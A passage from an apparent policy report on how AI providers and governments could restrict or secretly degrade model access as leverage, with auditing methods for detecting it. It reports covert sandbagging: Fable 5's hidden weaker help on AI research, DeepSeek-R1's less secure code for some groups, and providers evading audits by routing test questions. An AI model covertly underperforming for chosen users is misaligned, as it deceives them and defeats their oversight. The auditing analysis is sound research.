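These models would make the best fallbacks. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* notes that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max already pass the 2-trillion-parameter mark, and that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion.

The draft does not cover technology that is already public (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, 2026), so users could keep the models they have. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models online, and the commerce ministry has promised immediate clearance for open-source releases. But an analyst quoted in Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) said it was unclear what this would mean in practice, and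 that new paperwork could stop Chinese companies from offering their best open-weight models through foreign clouds, or delay them.

The rules were still a proposal in early December, but one duty already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting the listed technologies, and licensing a model's weights to foreign users counts as an export. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that the scope of this duty is unsettled. Registration gives Beijing a record of releases but doesn't stop them. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights almost three weeks after the duty began.

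Companies have also started to limit what they release. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot made their newest models worse at attacking computer systems and better at defending them. These could be early signs of a move away from open models, or separate decisions about money and safety. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of open models but isn't doing so now.

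If China did stop, American and European open models would remain. Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released new ones in October, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*, and Amazon followed with Ergo. Raschka puts the best American open model about three months behind the best Chinese one, so the lag between open models and the best model might settle near six months instead of three. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, the fallback's limit would drop from 59 to 35 percent of the best model's. But Washington could restrict future American releases too, which would leave Mistral and a few others.

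### If releases stop or one provider speeds up

A model that nobody updates falls one month further behind every month. Suppose that the best closed model handles 16-hour tasks today and the best open-weight model handles 8-hour ones. The table shows the task lengths they would handle a year later in three scenarios: both keep doubling every four months, new open releases stop, or the closed model starts doubling every two months while open models keep their old pace.

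| After one year | Leader | Fallback | Fallback's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their pace | 128 hours | 64 hours | 1/2 |
| Open releases stop | 128 hours | 8 hours | 1/16 |
| Leader doubles every two months | 1,024 hours | 64 hours | 1/16 |

The last two cases involve the same relative loss but different absolute losses. An office that needs to complete 40-hour projects could still do so with the fallback if the leader had sped up, but not if open releases had stopped. A country at war would be equally far behind its enemy in both cases.

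A provider that improves its models faster gains leverage without withholding anything, and no government can prevent this by stockpiling weights. A halt in open-weight releases is easier to prepare for, because a group of countries could pay for its own open-weight models and accept a longer but stable lag. A model a year behind the leader would still handle tasks one eighth as long, compared with one sixteenth after a year without releases.

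### Going back to people

No foreign government can withdraw a country's own staff, but employers can remove this fallback by cutting jobs and no longer training beginners. A 1,024-hour task would take one person about six months, so a country that had handed large amounts of such work to AI could not quickly find enough trained people to do it.

People can get much more out of a weaker model if they supervise it. In the earlier example of a 50-step job, the better model gets 98 percent of steps right and the weaker one 96 percent. If someone checks the work after every ten steps and sends back any block with an error, the better model needs about 6.1 blocks of work on average to finish the job and the weaker one about 7.5, which is only 23 percent more. This assumes that the person catches every error, which staff who have let a model do the work for years may no longer be able to do.

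## Total, partial and hidden restrictions

Users turn to a fallback when they notice that a service has stopped or got worse. The June suspension was obvious, but a provider can also restrict its service in ways that users may never discover. The table lists the main forms of restriction, from most to least visible.

| Form | What the user notices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full denial | The service stops | OpenAI's block on API requests from mainland China, 2024 |
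| Denial of the newest model | Only older models work | The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Access for vetted users only | An approval process, or no way to apply | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Refusal of some subjects | A refusal, or a notice that another model answered | Fable 5's filters on cyber and biology requests |
| Slower service or usage limits | Delays, a quota or an extra charge | The planned end of Fable 5's inclusion in subscriptions |
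| Silent switch to a weaker model | Perhaps worse answers under the same name | Researchers' simulations of dishonest sellers |
| Deliberately worse answers for chosen users or tasks | Perhaps nothing | Fable 5's original limits on AI research |

A provider's reasons for a restriction can be harder to see than the restriction. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in subscription plans for two weeks and then charge extra until it had enough computing capacity. Customers couldn't check how much capacity it had. A provider that wanted to put one country at a disadvantage could send that country's requests to its slowest servers and blame a shortage. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) presents an economic model of AI companies that may give some customers worse service than others. It says this behaviour is hard to measure, partly because deliberate degradation is difficult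 to tell from a real shortage.

### Access for approved users

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to cyber defenders and companies that supply critical software, through Project Glasswing, because it considered the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws too dangerous for general release. A bank or hospital outside the programme couldn't buy the model. Anthropic still kept Fable public and Mythos restricted in September, when its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described them as two forms of one model with different levels of safeguards.

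OpenAI has also released models in stages. In late June it limited GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government had approved, which left out ordinary subscribers. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. In the announcement, OpenAI promised paying ChatGPT users and developers access within days but didn't mention free users. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would reserve the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

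These delays do little harm to most users. Fable 5 reached the public about two months after Mythos Preview reached its first users. If task length doubles every four months, the rate used earlier, a user who is always two months behind can handle tasks about 71 percent as long as users with early access can. Cyber defenders are worse off, because the abilities they need most are still withheld from the public version.

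A government that controls an approved list, as Washington would under the "trusted partners" scheme, could use the list to bargain quite effectively. It could offer a place as a reward and readmit an excluded member as soon as that member complied. Both sides could see whether the government had kept its word. The harm from exclusion may be modest, but the threat is credible because the government would lose little by carrying it out.

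### Refusing some subjects

Fable 5's public release came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and block those on certain subjects. When a classifier flags a request about cyber attacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the user is switched to Opus 4.8 and notified. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities, risks and safeguards, a blocked request in software that uses the API instead fails with a stated reason, and the developer decides whether to try another model.

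In Anthropic's early data, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but their effect on a particular user could be very different. At launch they blocked most requests about biology and chemistry, so a drug company might have lost Fable 5 for much of its research while an insurer hardly noticed the filters. Anthropic adopted them for safety, but a government could use the same technique to hold back another country's laboratories while still selling that country everything else. The laboratories would at least know about the restriction and could take the blocked work to another provider.

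### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic handled one subject differently. In the original 319-page system card of 9 June, it disclosed that Fable 5 would give less effective help with building frontier AI, and that users would not see when this happened. Its examples were systems for the first and largest stage of training a model, systems that spread training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. It named three methods:

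- *Prompt modification* changes the text the model receives. A provider could, for example, add an instruction to keep the answer general.
- *Steering vectors* change the model's internal calculations while it writes. Engineers find a pattern of numbers linked to some behaviour and add it to those calculations, or subtract it, to make the behaviour more or less likely.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small set of weights to adjust the model. The provider can apply them to chosen requests and leave the main model as it was.

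With each method, the user still gets an answer from Fable 5. A researcher who asked for help with a training system might spend days on a poor design without suspecting the model, whereas a cyber defender whose request went to Opus 4.8 would know to look elsewhere.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they made up 0.1 percent of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected about 30 percent of their requests. If each sent ten times the average, the limits would have affected about 3 percent.

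The limits applied to a type of task, and Anthropic did not single out any foreign state. It said it feared speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, even if they were partly commercial, but that the secrecy was a serious mistake.

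Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that criticism began within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the AI group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while undermining others who tried to do the same. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic could restrict its product, but asked why it hadn't used a visible filter, as it did for cybersecurity and biology.

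On 10 June Anthropic told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible. According to the revised system card of 11 June, these requests now go to an Opus model in the same way as the others, so the restriction remains but is no longer hidden.

The critics learned about the hidden limits from Anthropic's own document. Willison credits the writer Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage, and none of these accounts mentions anyone finding the limits by testing the model. A company secretly weakening its service to a foreign government would be unlikely to publish the fact. Engineering flaws might still reveal it, since early prototypes of Anthropic's limits made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly.

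### Crypto AG

Governments have secretly sold weakened products before. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made encryption machines for diplomatic and military messages. In 2020 The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought it in 1970. More than 120 countries used its equipment. The company sold secure machines to some friendly governments and weakened ones to other governments, whose messages American and German analysts could then read. The Germans left in the 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018.

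The weakened machines encrypted and decrypted messages correctly, so customers saw nothing wrong in daily use. Some became suspicious anyway. In 1986 President Reagan publicly cited intercepted Libyan messages as proof that Libya was behind a bombing in Berlin. Iran, another customer, later arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, although he did not know who really owned the company.

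Crypto AG gave its owners what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, the power to watch. The owners couldn't use the weakness in the machines as a threat, because any customer who learned of it would have stopped using them. Customers could take a machine apart and study it, but users of an online model can't inspect the model itself, and the provider can change it from one request to the next.

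### Political triggers in DeepSeek's code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote less secure code for some customers. The researchers gave it 50 coding tasks, pairing each with 121 customer descriptions that were irrelevant to the task, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent each combination five times, for 30,250 requests in total. A second AI model scored the security of each answer. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

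DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of its answers when the request gave no context. Lawfare reports 16 percent for a Western open-weight model in the same test. DeepSeek's rate rose to 27.2 percent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. It also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan.

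The Tibet result is fairly weak evidence on its own. CrowdStrike sent 50 tasks five times each, and of the 250 answers, the number with vulnerabilities rose from about 48 to 68. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a rise this large in roughly one comparison in 60, and CrowdStrike tested 121 descriptions. Chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, because mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code.

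CrowdStrike didn't establish why this happened, but it thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things, which then affected its code. In that case, customers got worse code although nobody had decided to harm them. CrowdStrike sells protection against software flaws, so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

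CrowdStrike tested the published weights, without the filters that DeepSeek's own service might add. A government that downloads a model is therefore safe from later changes but not from flaws already in it. It can at least repeat the test with its own tasks, as often as it likes.

### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Many companies rent out the same open-weight models, and some might save money by secretly answering with a cheaper one. Researchers have developed statistical tests to detect this. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes the basic method of running a reference copy of the model and checking whether the service behaves the same way.

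A recent method, *API-TAIL* (2026), works as follows:

1. The tester sends the service 200 questions and keeps the answers.
2. The reference copy calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token in those answers. An unlikely token counts as surprising.
3. Each answer gets a score, z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation. Answers that the model really wrote mostly score near 0.
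4. The tester adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, such as how much randomness the service allows.
5. The tester counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than an honest copy would produce under any of a range of ordinary settings, the service fails.

The researchers checked the method on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and it wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9 percent of the time. They then simulated cheating by mixing in answers from other models. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected this at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When the share was a twentieth, the median detection rate across the settings was about 55 percent. A 200-question test cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

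The substitutes that most resembled the real model were the hardest to detect. In one setting the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and when it supplied a tenth of the answers, the test missed it essentially every time, even with 400 questions. A company that wanted to downgrade a customer quietly would probably choose this kind of substitute.

The method also requires the model's weights. Nobody outside Anthropic has a copy of Fable 5 to run as a reference, unless they have stolen one or Anthropic has shared one.

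### Watching for changes

A tester without the weights can still compare a service with its own past behaviour. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company offers a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found 9 likely changes at Fireworks' 14 endpoints and 11 at Chutes' 71. Monitoring one endpoint this way would cost 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned the probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also found that these probabilities give stronger guarantees than the answers alone, where a provider reveals them.

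Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a way to detect changes to a model from its answers alone. They look for prompts to which the model has two almost equally likely first words. For example, it might answer "yes" about half the time and "no" the other half. Even a tiny change to the model can tip this balance. If the tester then asks 20 times and gets the same word every time, the model has almost certainly changed, since an unchanged one would do that about once in 500,000 attempts. The team found such prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tested. Their method costs about one-thirtieth as much as earlier ones that also use only the answers.

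A simpler check compares token counts, since different models split text into tokens differently. In a simulation, *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) switched a service from one Chinese model, GLM-5.3, to another, Kimi K3, without changing the service's name. The token counts for a fixed set of questions matched the reference exactly before the switch and were off by 71 to 73 afterwards. The check would not catch a steering vector, which changes a model's answers but not how it splits text.

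These methods need a record from before the restriction began, so they would not detect a service that was worse from the first day. They also can't distinguish sabotage from an upgrade, a new type of chip or a software fix. A provider may be able to recognise the tests, and *Ventor-QTest* (2026) warns that a provider can defeat tests built on recognisable questions by sending those questions to the good model and everything else to the bad one.

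Restrictions that depend on the customer are also hard to detect, because a test shows only how the service treats the account that runs it. Researchers in France can monitor a model every hour without learning what a ministry in Indonesia receives. The ministry could send the same questions from its own account and from one that the provider can't connect to it, then compare the answers. This would not require the model's weights or old records, but it would miss a restriction based on the subject of the question, because that would affect both accounts.

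### How long it took to explain an accident

In August and September 2025, users had to work out whether Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs. The first, on 5 August, sent 0.8 percent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose. Some users began complaining that month, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the complaints it usually receives.

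Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. A routine change on 29 August made the first bug much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and began fixing the bugs on 2 September. Its status notice, which Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, gave dates for the problems. Anthropic published its full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug appeared.

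Users noticed the fault early but couldn't establish its cause. Their reports conflicted, partly because users who were routed to the wrong servers tended to be routed there again, while others had no trouble. A provider that degraded its service for selected customers would produce the same mix of complaints. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders had little means of checking.

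Anthropic's tests also missed the fault, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Even though Anthropic could inspect its own servers and had good reason to find the problem, it took about three weeks to start a formal investigation. A foreign customer would have a much harder time finding a fault that its provider wanted to hide.

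### Why rare degradation is hard to prove

A tester may never encounter a rare restriction. If it affects a share r of requests at random, the chance that N test requests include at least one affected request is

1 − (1 − r)^N

Anthropic's hidden limits affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. A random sample of 200 requests would have about a 6 percent chance of including at least one affected request. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 10,000 requests, and one bad answer among them would not prove that a restriction existed. Someone who knew which subject to test would need far fewer requests, but the secrecy of the restriction would keep most people from knowing.

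Measuring quality takes many tests too, because even a good model sometimes fails. Suppose a model normally completes 90 percent of a ministry's tasks. The table shows roughly how many tasks the ministry would have to check before and after a suspected change for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

| Success rate after the change | Tasks needed before and after |
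|---|---|
| 70% | 60 each |
| 80% | 200 each |
| 85% | 680 each |
| 89% | 15,000 each |

The last row shows that selective degradation can be much harder to detect. If a provider lowers the success rate from 90 to 80 percent on only one task in ten, the overall rate falls to 89 percent. The ministry then needs about 75 times as many tests to detect the drop as it would if the provider had degraded every task. It would need far fewer if it guessed which tasks to examine separately.

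Even a convincing test would not show whether the degradation was intentional. Answers can also get worse because of a bug, a cheaper model, an overcautious safety filter or training of the kind CrowdStrike suspected at DeepSeek. To prove that a government had ordered the degradation, a target would probably need documents or a witness from inside the provider.

### Why a secret penalty cannot coerce

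Hidden degradation can do as much harm as an open cutoff. The ministry in the earlier example lost 72 units of value over two years after an open withdrawal. If a provider secretly delivered 3 fewer units of value each month, the ministry would have no reason to switch and would also lose 72 units over the same period.

The provider would win no concession, however. To give in, a target has to know that it is being penalized, what the provider wants and that the penalty will end if it complies. A ministry that thinks the model just handles its documents poorly knows none of these things. When the GPS signal was openly blurred, users at least knew about the errors and could build a correction for them.

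The sender could tell the target about the restriction privately and keep it secret from everyone else. But the target could then test the service, move its work or publish the threat. If it complied, it would also have trouble confirming that its full service had returned, because the degradation was hard to detect in the first place. The target would therefore be less likely to believe the sender's promise to stop, and less willing to comply.

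Hidden degradation is more useful for weakening a rival than for winning concessions from it. Continuing to use a sabotaged model may harm a military opponent more than losing the model and finding another. Customers who suspect sabotage have reason to keep sensitive work away from foreign providers, including honest ones, which would struggle to prove they had done nothing wrong. After Fable 5's release, Lambert concluded that users need models they can inspect and control themselves.

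## Who could impose a cutoff, and what it would cost them

Today, either the company that runs an AI model or a government with legal power over that company can restrict access to the model. If a government built AGI itself, alone or with allies, the same people would both decide on a cutoff and carry it out.

### Who has to agree

A company can act on its own, sometimes on one person's decision. In September 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused Ukraine's request to switch on the company's Starlink satellite internet near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian warships with sea drones. Chavez notes that SpaceX did not need an American order to limit Ukraine's use of the service. Ukraine had no comparable network, so it kept using Starlink on SpaceX's terms.

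Anthropic also acted alone in September 2025, when it stopped selling to companies majority-owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, even if those companies operated elsewhere. The customers it cut off were better placed than Ukraine because several other companies sold similar models.

A government can order all the companies under its jurisdiction to act at once and punish any that refuse. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, argues in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* that the threat of criminal penalties made a supposedly voluntary American system coercive in practice. Sometimes a government only has to ask. According to RANE, a risk analysis firm, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at Washington's request but said it did not want such vetting to become permanent.

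The number of officials who must agree depends on the legal tool. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic its June letter without review by other agencies. Formal rules can involve more of the government. In November the department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and its announcement described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

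No state runs an AGI project, so how quickly one could impose a cutoff is a matter of conjecture. In a national project, a head of government could probably order a cutoff as easily as any other official action, and no company would have a commercial reason to object or sue. In a joint project, much would depend on the voting rules. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build the Eurofighter jet together, for example, and until January 2024 Germany blocked a sale to Saudi Arabia that Britain wanted. Any one member of a joint AGI project could deny a foreign customer access if every member had to approve each customer, or prevent a cutoff if every member had to approve that.

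| Who controls access | Who has to agree | Likely speed | Who could replace the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company acting alone | Its managers, sometimes one person | Minutes to hours | Other companies |
| A government ordering companies | One department, or several for a formal rule | Hours for a letter, months for a rule | Companies the order doesn't cover |
| A national AGI project | The head of government or a delegate | Possibly minutes | Another AGI provider, if one exists |
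| A joint AGI project | As many members as its rules require | Days or longer | Another AGI provider, if one exists |

Joint decisions can be quick. The EU needs all its member states to agree on sanctions, yet it published the order cutting seven Russian banks off from SWIFT within a week of the invasion of Ukraine.

### Lost customers and lost trust

Anthropic voluntarily accepted the cost of the 2025 ban, which an executive told the *Financial Times* would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars in lost revenue. The company's sales were then running at more than $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200–300 million would have been about 4 to 6 percent of them.

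Cutting off every foreign customer would cost far more. Anthropic said in 2025 that almost 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. The foreign share of its revenue was probably lower, since much of its income comes from businesses. But Microsoft and Alphabet, which owns Google, each make about half their sales abroad.

Suppose an AI company has sales of 100, of which 40 come from abroad, and it withdraws from a country that spends 1. If its other foreign customers fear the same treatment and move 5 percent of their spending elsewhere, the company loses about 2 more, twice what it lost by withdrawing.

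A government that orders the cutoff bears little of this cost directly. If an order costs American companies $10 billion in foreign sales on which they would have made a 20 percent profit, the US Treasury loses about $420 million in corporate tax. The companies' owners and staff bear most of the rest, so the cost restrains the government only if it cares about their losses or fears their lobbying.

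The US government worries about losing markets to China. RANE warns that limits on American models could help Chinese rivals sell theirs abroad. Reiners points out that in 2025 the Trump administration relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China because it feared giving the market to Huawei. This concern applies more strongly to allies, who can buy American AI or replace it with Chinese models.

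### What targets could withhold in return

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds optics and chip materials to ASML's machines and Korean memory as supplies that allies could withhold. But it argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use these supplies to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It says Washington would probably resist even a cooperative effort by these countries to build their own AI capacity. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, use security relationships to discourage countries from taking part, or invoke the trade law that lets it restrict semiconductor imports on national security grounds.

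The AI provider also has an advantage in speed. If ASML stopped delivering lithography machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they have, though stopping maintenance would hurt them sooner. American data centres would keep running on installed chips. Retaliation would therefore slow the growth of American computing power over months or years, while an AI cutoff could stop a ministry's work the same day. The target would need a tolerable fallback until its retaliation took effect.

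China's hold over minerals is stronger. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent. In October 2025 China announced broader export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and chipmaking. Three weeks later, in a wider trade truce, China agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The truce also covered tariffs, but it shows that the United States will relax an export control when the other side can do it serious harm.

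Most countries have nothing comparable. Chatham House advises those that control a specialised part of the supply chain to use it to bargain for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. A country is more likely to get such a deal before it depends on the model, because it can still credibly walk away from negotiations.

### Cheaper ways to press an ally

The June suspension supports Reiners's argument that Washington has ways to coerce its allies that do less damage at home. The order also cut off Americans' access to Fable 5, which would not help Washington win concessions from an ally such as Denmark.

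But an AI cutoff doesn't have to be that broad. AGI would do many kinds of work for many customers, so a sender could withhold it from one ministry, for one task or for one week. If a foreign ministry spends $20 million a year on an American model, cutting it off would lose the provider at most that much revenue each year, plus whatever trust the cutoff damages. By comparison, a 10 percent tariff on $50 billion of imports from the ministry's country could cost American buyers up to $5 billion. Reiners's argument applies much more strongly to a blanket shutdown than to a narrow one.

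The United States imposed a narrow information cutoff on Ukraine in March 2025, when it stopped sharing intelligence and suspended Ukrainian access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government programme. It resumed intelligence sharing about a week later, when Ukraine accepted a proposed 30-day ceasefire. Washington had also paused weapons deliveries, so we can't tell how much the loss of information contributed to Ukraine's decision. Still, the case fits the conditions for successful coercion, since Ukraine had no adequate replacement, knew what Washington wanted, and regained access after it agreed.

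But narrow cutoffs are easier to get around. A ministry might use another department's account or ask a contractor to run its requests. Whoever imposed the cutoff could then widen it to the whole government or country, but the cost would rise and more companies would object.

### Why using the threat can weaken it

A threat that works costs the sender no sales, because the service never stops. The United States didn't have to sanction SWIFT for it to disconnect Iranian banks in 2018. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. Ukraine signed a deal two months later, but it was under so much other pressure that the effect of any such threat is unclear.

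*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, advises governments that control a chokepoint to keep it as a deterrent rather than use it routinely. Using it gives customers a reason to find another supplier. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own producers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*).

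According to Clayton and colleagues' formula, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 5, losing suppliers that have a 90 percent share of spending raises buyers' costs by 78 percent. If a first cutoff leads buyers to move a tenth of their total spending to other suppliers, a second one raises their costs by 50 percent.

Before the substitutes are ready, though, a cutoff can strengthen the sender, because other targets now believe it would do it again. In the earlier example, a ministry would lose 72 units in a cutoff, and a refusal raised the chance of a cutoff by 25 percentage points, so the sender could extract 18. Suppose the sender cuts off another country first. The ministry now thinks a refusal would raise the chance by 50 points, and hurried preparations have reduced its potential loss to 50, so the sender can extract 25. A few years later, when the ministry has a good fallback and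 would lose only 20, the sender can extract 10 if a refusal still raises the chance by 50 points.

A sender that cares mostly about the next year may therefore use the threat even though doing so will weaken its position later. A threat alone can start this decline, as it did when Russia began building SPFS.

### What allies did after June 2026

Europe mostly responded by trying to reduce its dependence while asking for better access. In June the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance. The lowest requires infrastructure in the EU, and the highest requires full control of the supply chain, free of interference from outside the EU. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, which in some cases would mean replacing American services with European ones.

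Chavez doubts that this would remove the risk, because a European-owned service may still run on American chips, models and updates. He sees more promise in Washington binding itself to clear rules, which it has so far done only in limited cases, such as its promise of chips to the United Arab Emirates.

The EU did not get the guarantees of access that its digital official Roberto Viola had sought in Washington. When it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June, its only assurances were informal ones that it would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's machines, according to Reiners. The EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Reiners also says the EU and Canada are looking to join forces to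 bargain better and explore alternatives to American AI.

Money has been slower to arrive. The Commission estimates that "tech sovereignty" would need at least €500 billion of investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. At a conference in Paris on 3 December, eight large companies, including ASML, Mistral and Siemens, promised joint AI projects. Another 80 companies presented projects worth just over €3 billion in total (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026)), or about 0.6 percent of the Commission's estimate. Brookings reports that public money for Europe's planned AI gigafactories has shrunk from a target of €20 billion in early 2025 to a maximum of €10 billion.

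Japan shows how hard it is to escape dependence entirely. Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organisations, is building models for robots and factories, but it plans to run them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings concludes that Japan's industrial data and robotics give it leverage but no independence in computing.

Washington may also discourage such projects. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter saying that Pax Silica members could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was apparently aimed at an AI organisation that China had launched in July, but the wording could cover a project run by allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

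### American policy in December 2026

By early December the US government had announced neither a general ban on foreigners using frontier models nor a general right of access for them. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had ended, though the Commerce Department could reimpose them. Officials otherwise relied on private requests and an unpublished testing framework.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two people who said in July that the government was deciding which companies could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made those choices. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve private companies' releases. If the report is right, a foreign bank left off a list may be unable to find out whether a company or an official excluded it.

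The White House framework for testing AI models began as a voluntary arrangement under a June executive order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised it in August but not published it. In October, Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He said it was unclear which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

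The formal rules that took effect on 19 November deal with chips. They require a licence to supply chips to large data centres in any country that serve Chinese companies, even remotely, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). They also require licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and they cancelled the Biden administration's 2025 rule on exporting model weights.

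On 15 November, the day the Commerce Department issued this rule, Singapore joined the United States and eight other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. The signatories recognised the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The new licences still applied to Singapore. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that some EU countries had objected to the declaration's vague definitions and feared it would limit their freedom to regulate.

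The White House's agreement with leading AI companies concerns safety. When officials met the signatories on 3 December, they set dates for external auditors, board reviews and internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists no commitment on foreign access.

Allies could still lose some access without Washington deciding to coerce them. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects security officials to move from questioning open-weight models to asking whether a model could be stolen from a foreign data centre or jailbroken by a paying customer. Each resulting restriction could have a reasonable safety purpose, but together they would reduce foreign users' access and give Washington more ways to decide who gets it.

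### If there were only one AGI provider

Assume that one provider has AGI, one government controls it, and no other system comes close. This case is hypothetical because nobody has built AGI and several companies sell frontier models.

A monopoly provider could expect most of its customers back after a cutoff, because they would have no competitor to switch to. That makes a cutoff cheaper, but perhaps not free, because a monopolist also earns more from each customer. If a foreign customer spends 100 a year, a competitive seller with a 3 percent margin that loses this customer for ten years gives up 30 in profit. A monopolist with a 60 percent margin gives up 15 if it cuts the customer off for three months, and 60 if it does so for a year.

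The provider might also have other uses for its computing power. If it could sell the freed capacity at home for 90% of what foreigners had paid, the cutoff would cost it only 10% of that revenue. If AGI made the home economy grow very quickly, foreign sales would matter less to the government too. At first, though, the provider would need foreign chips, machines and minerals.

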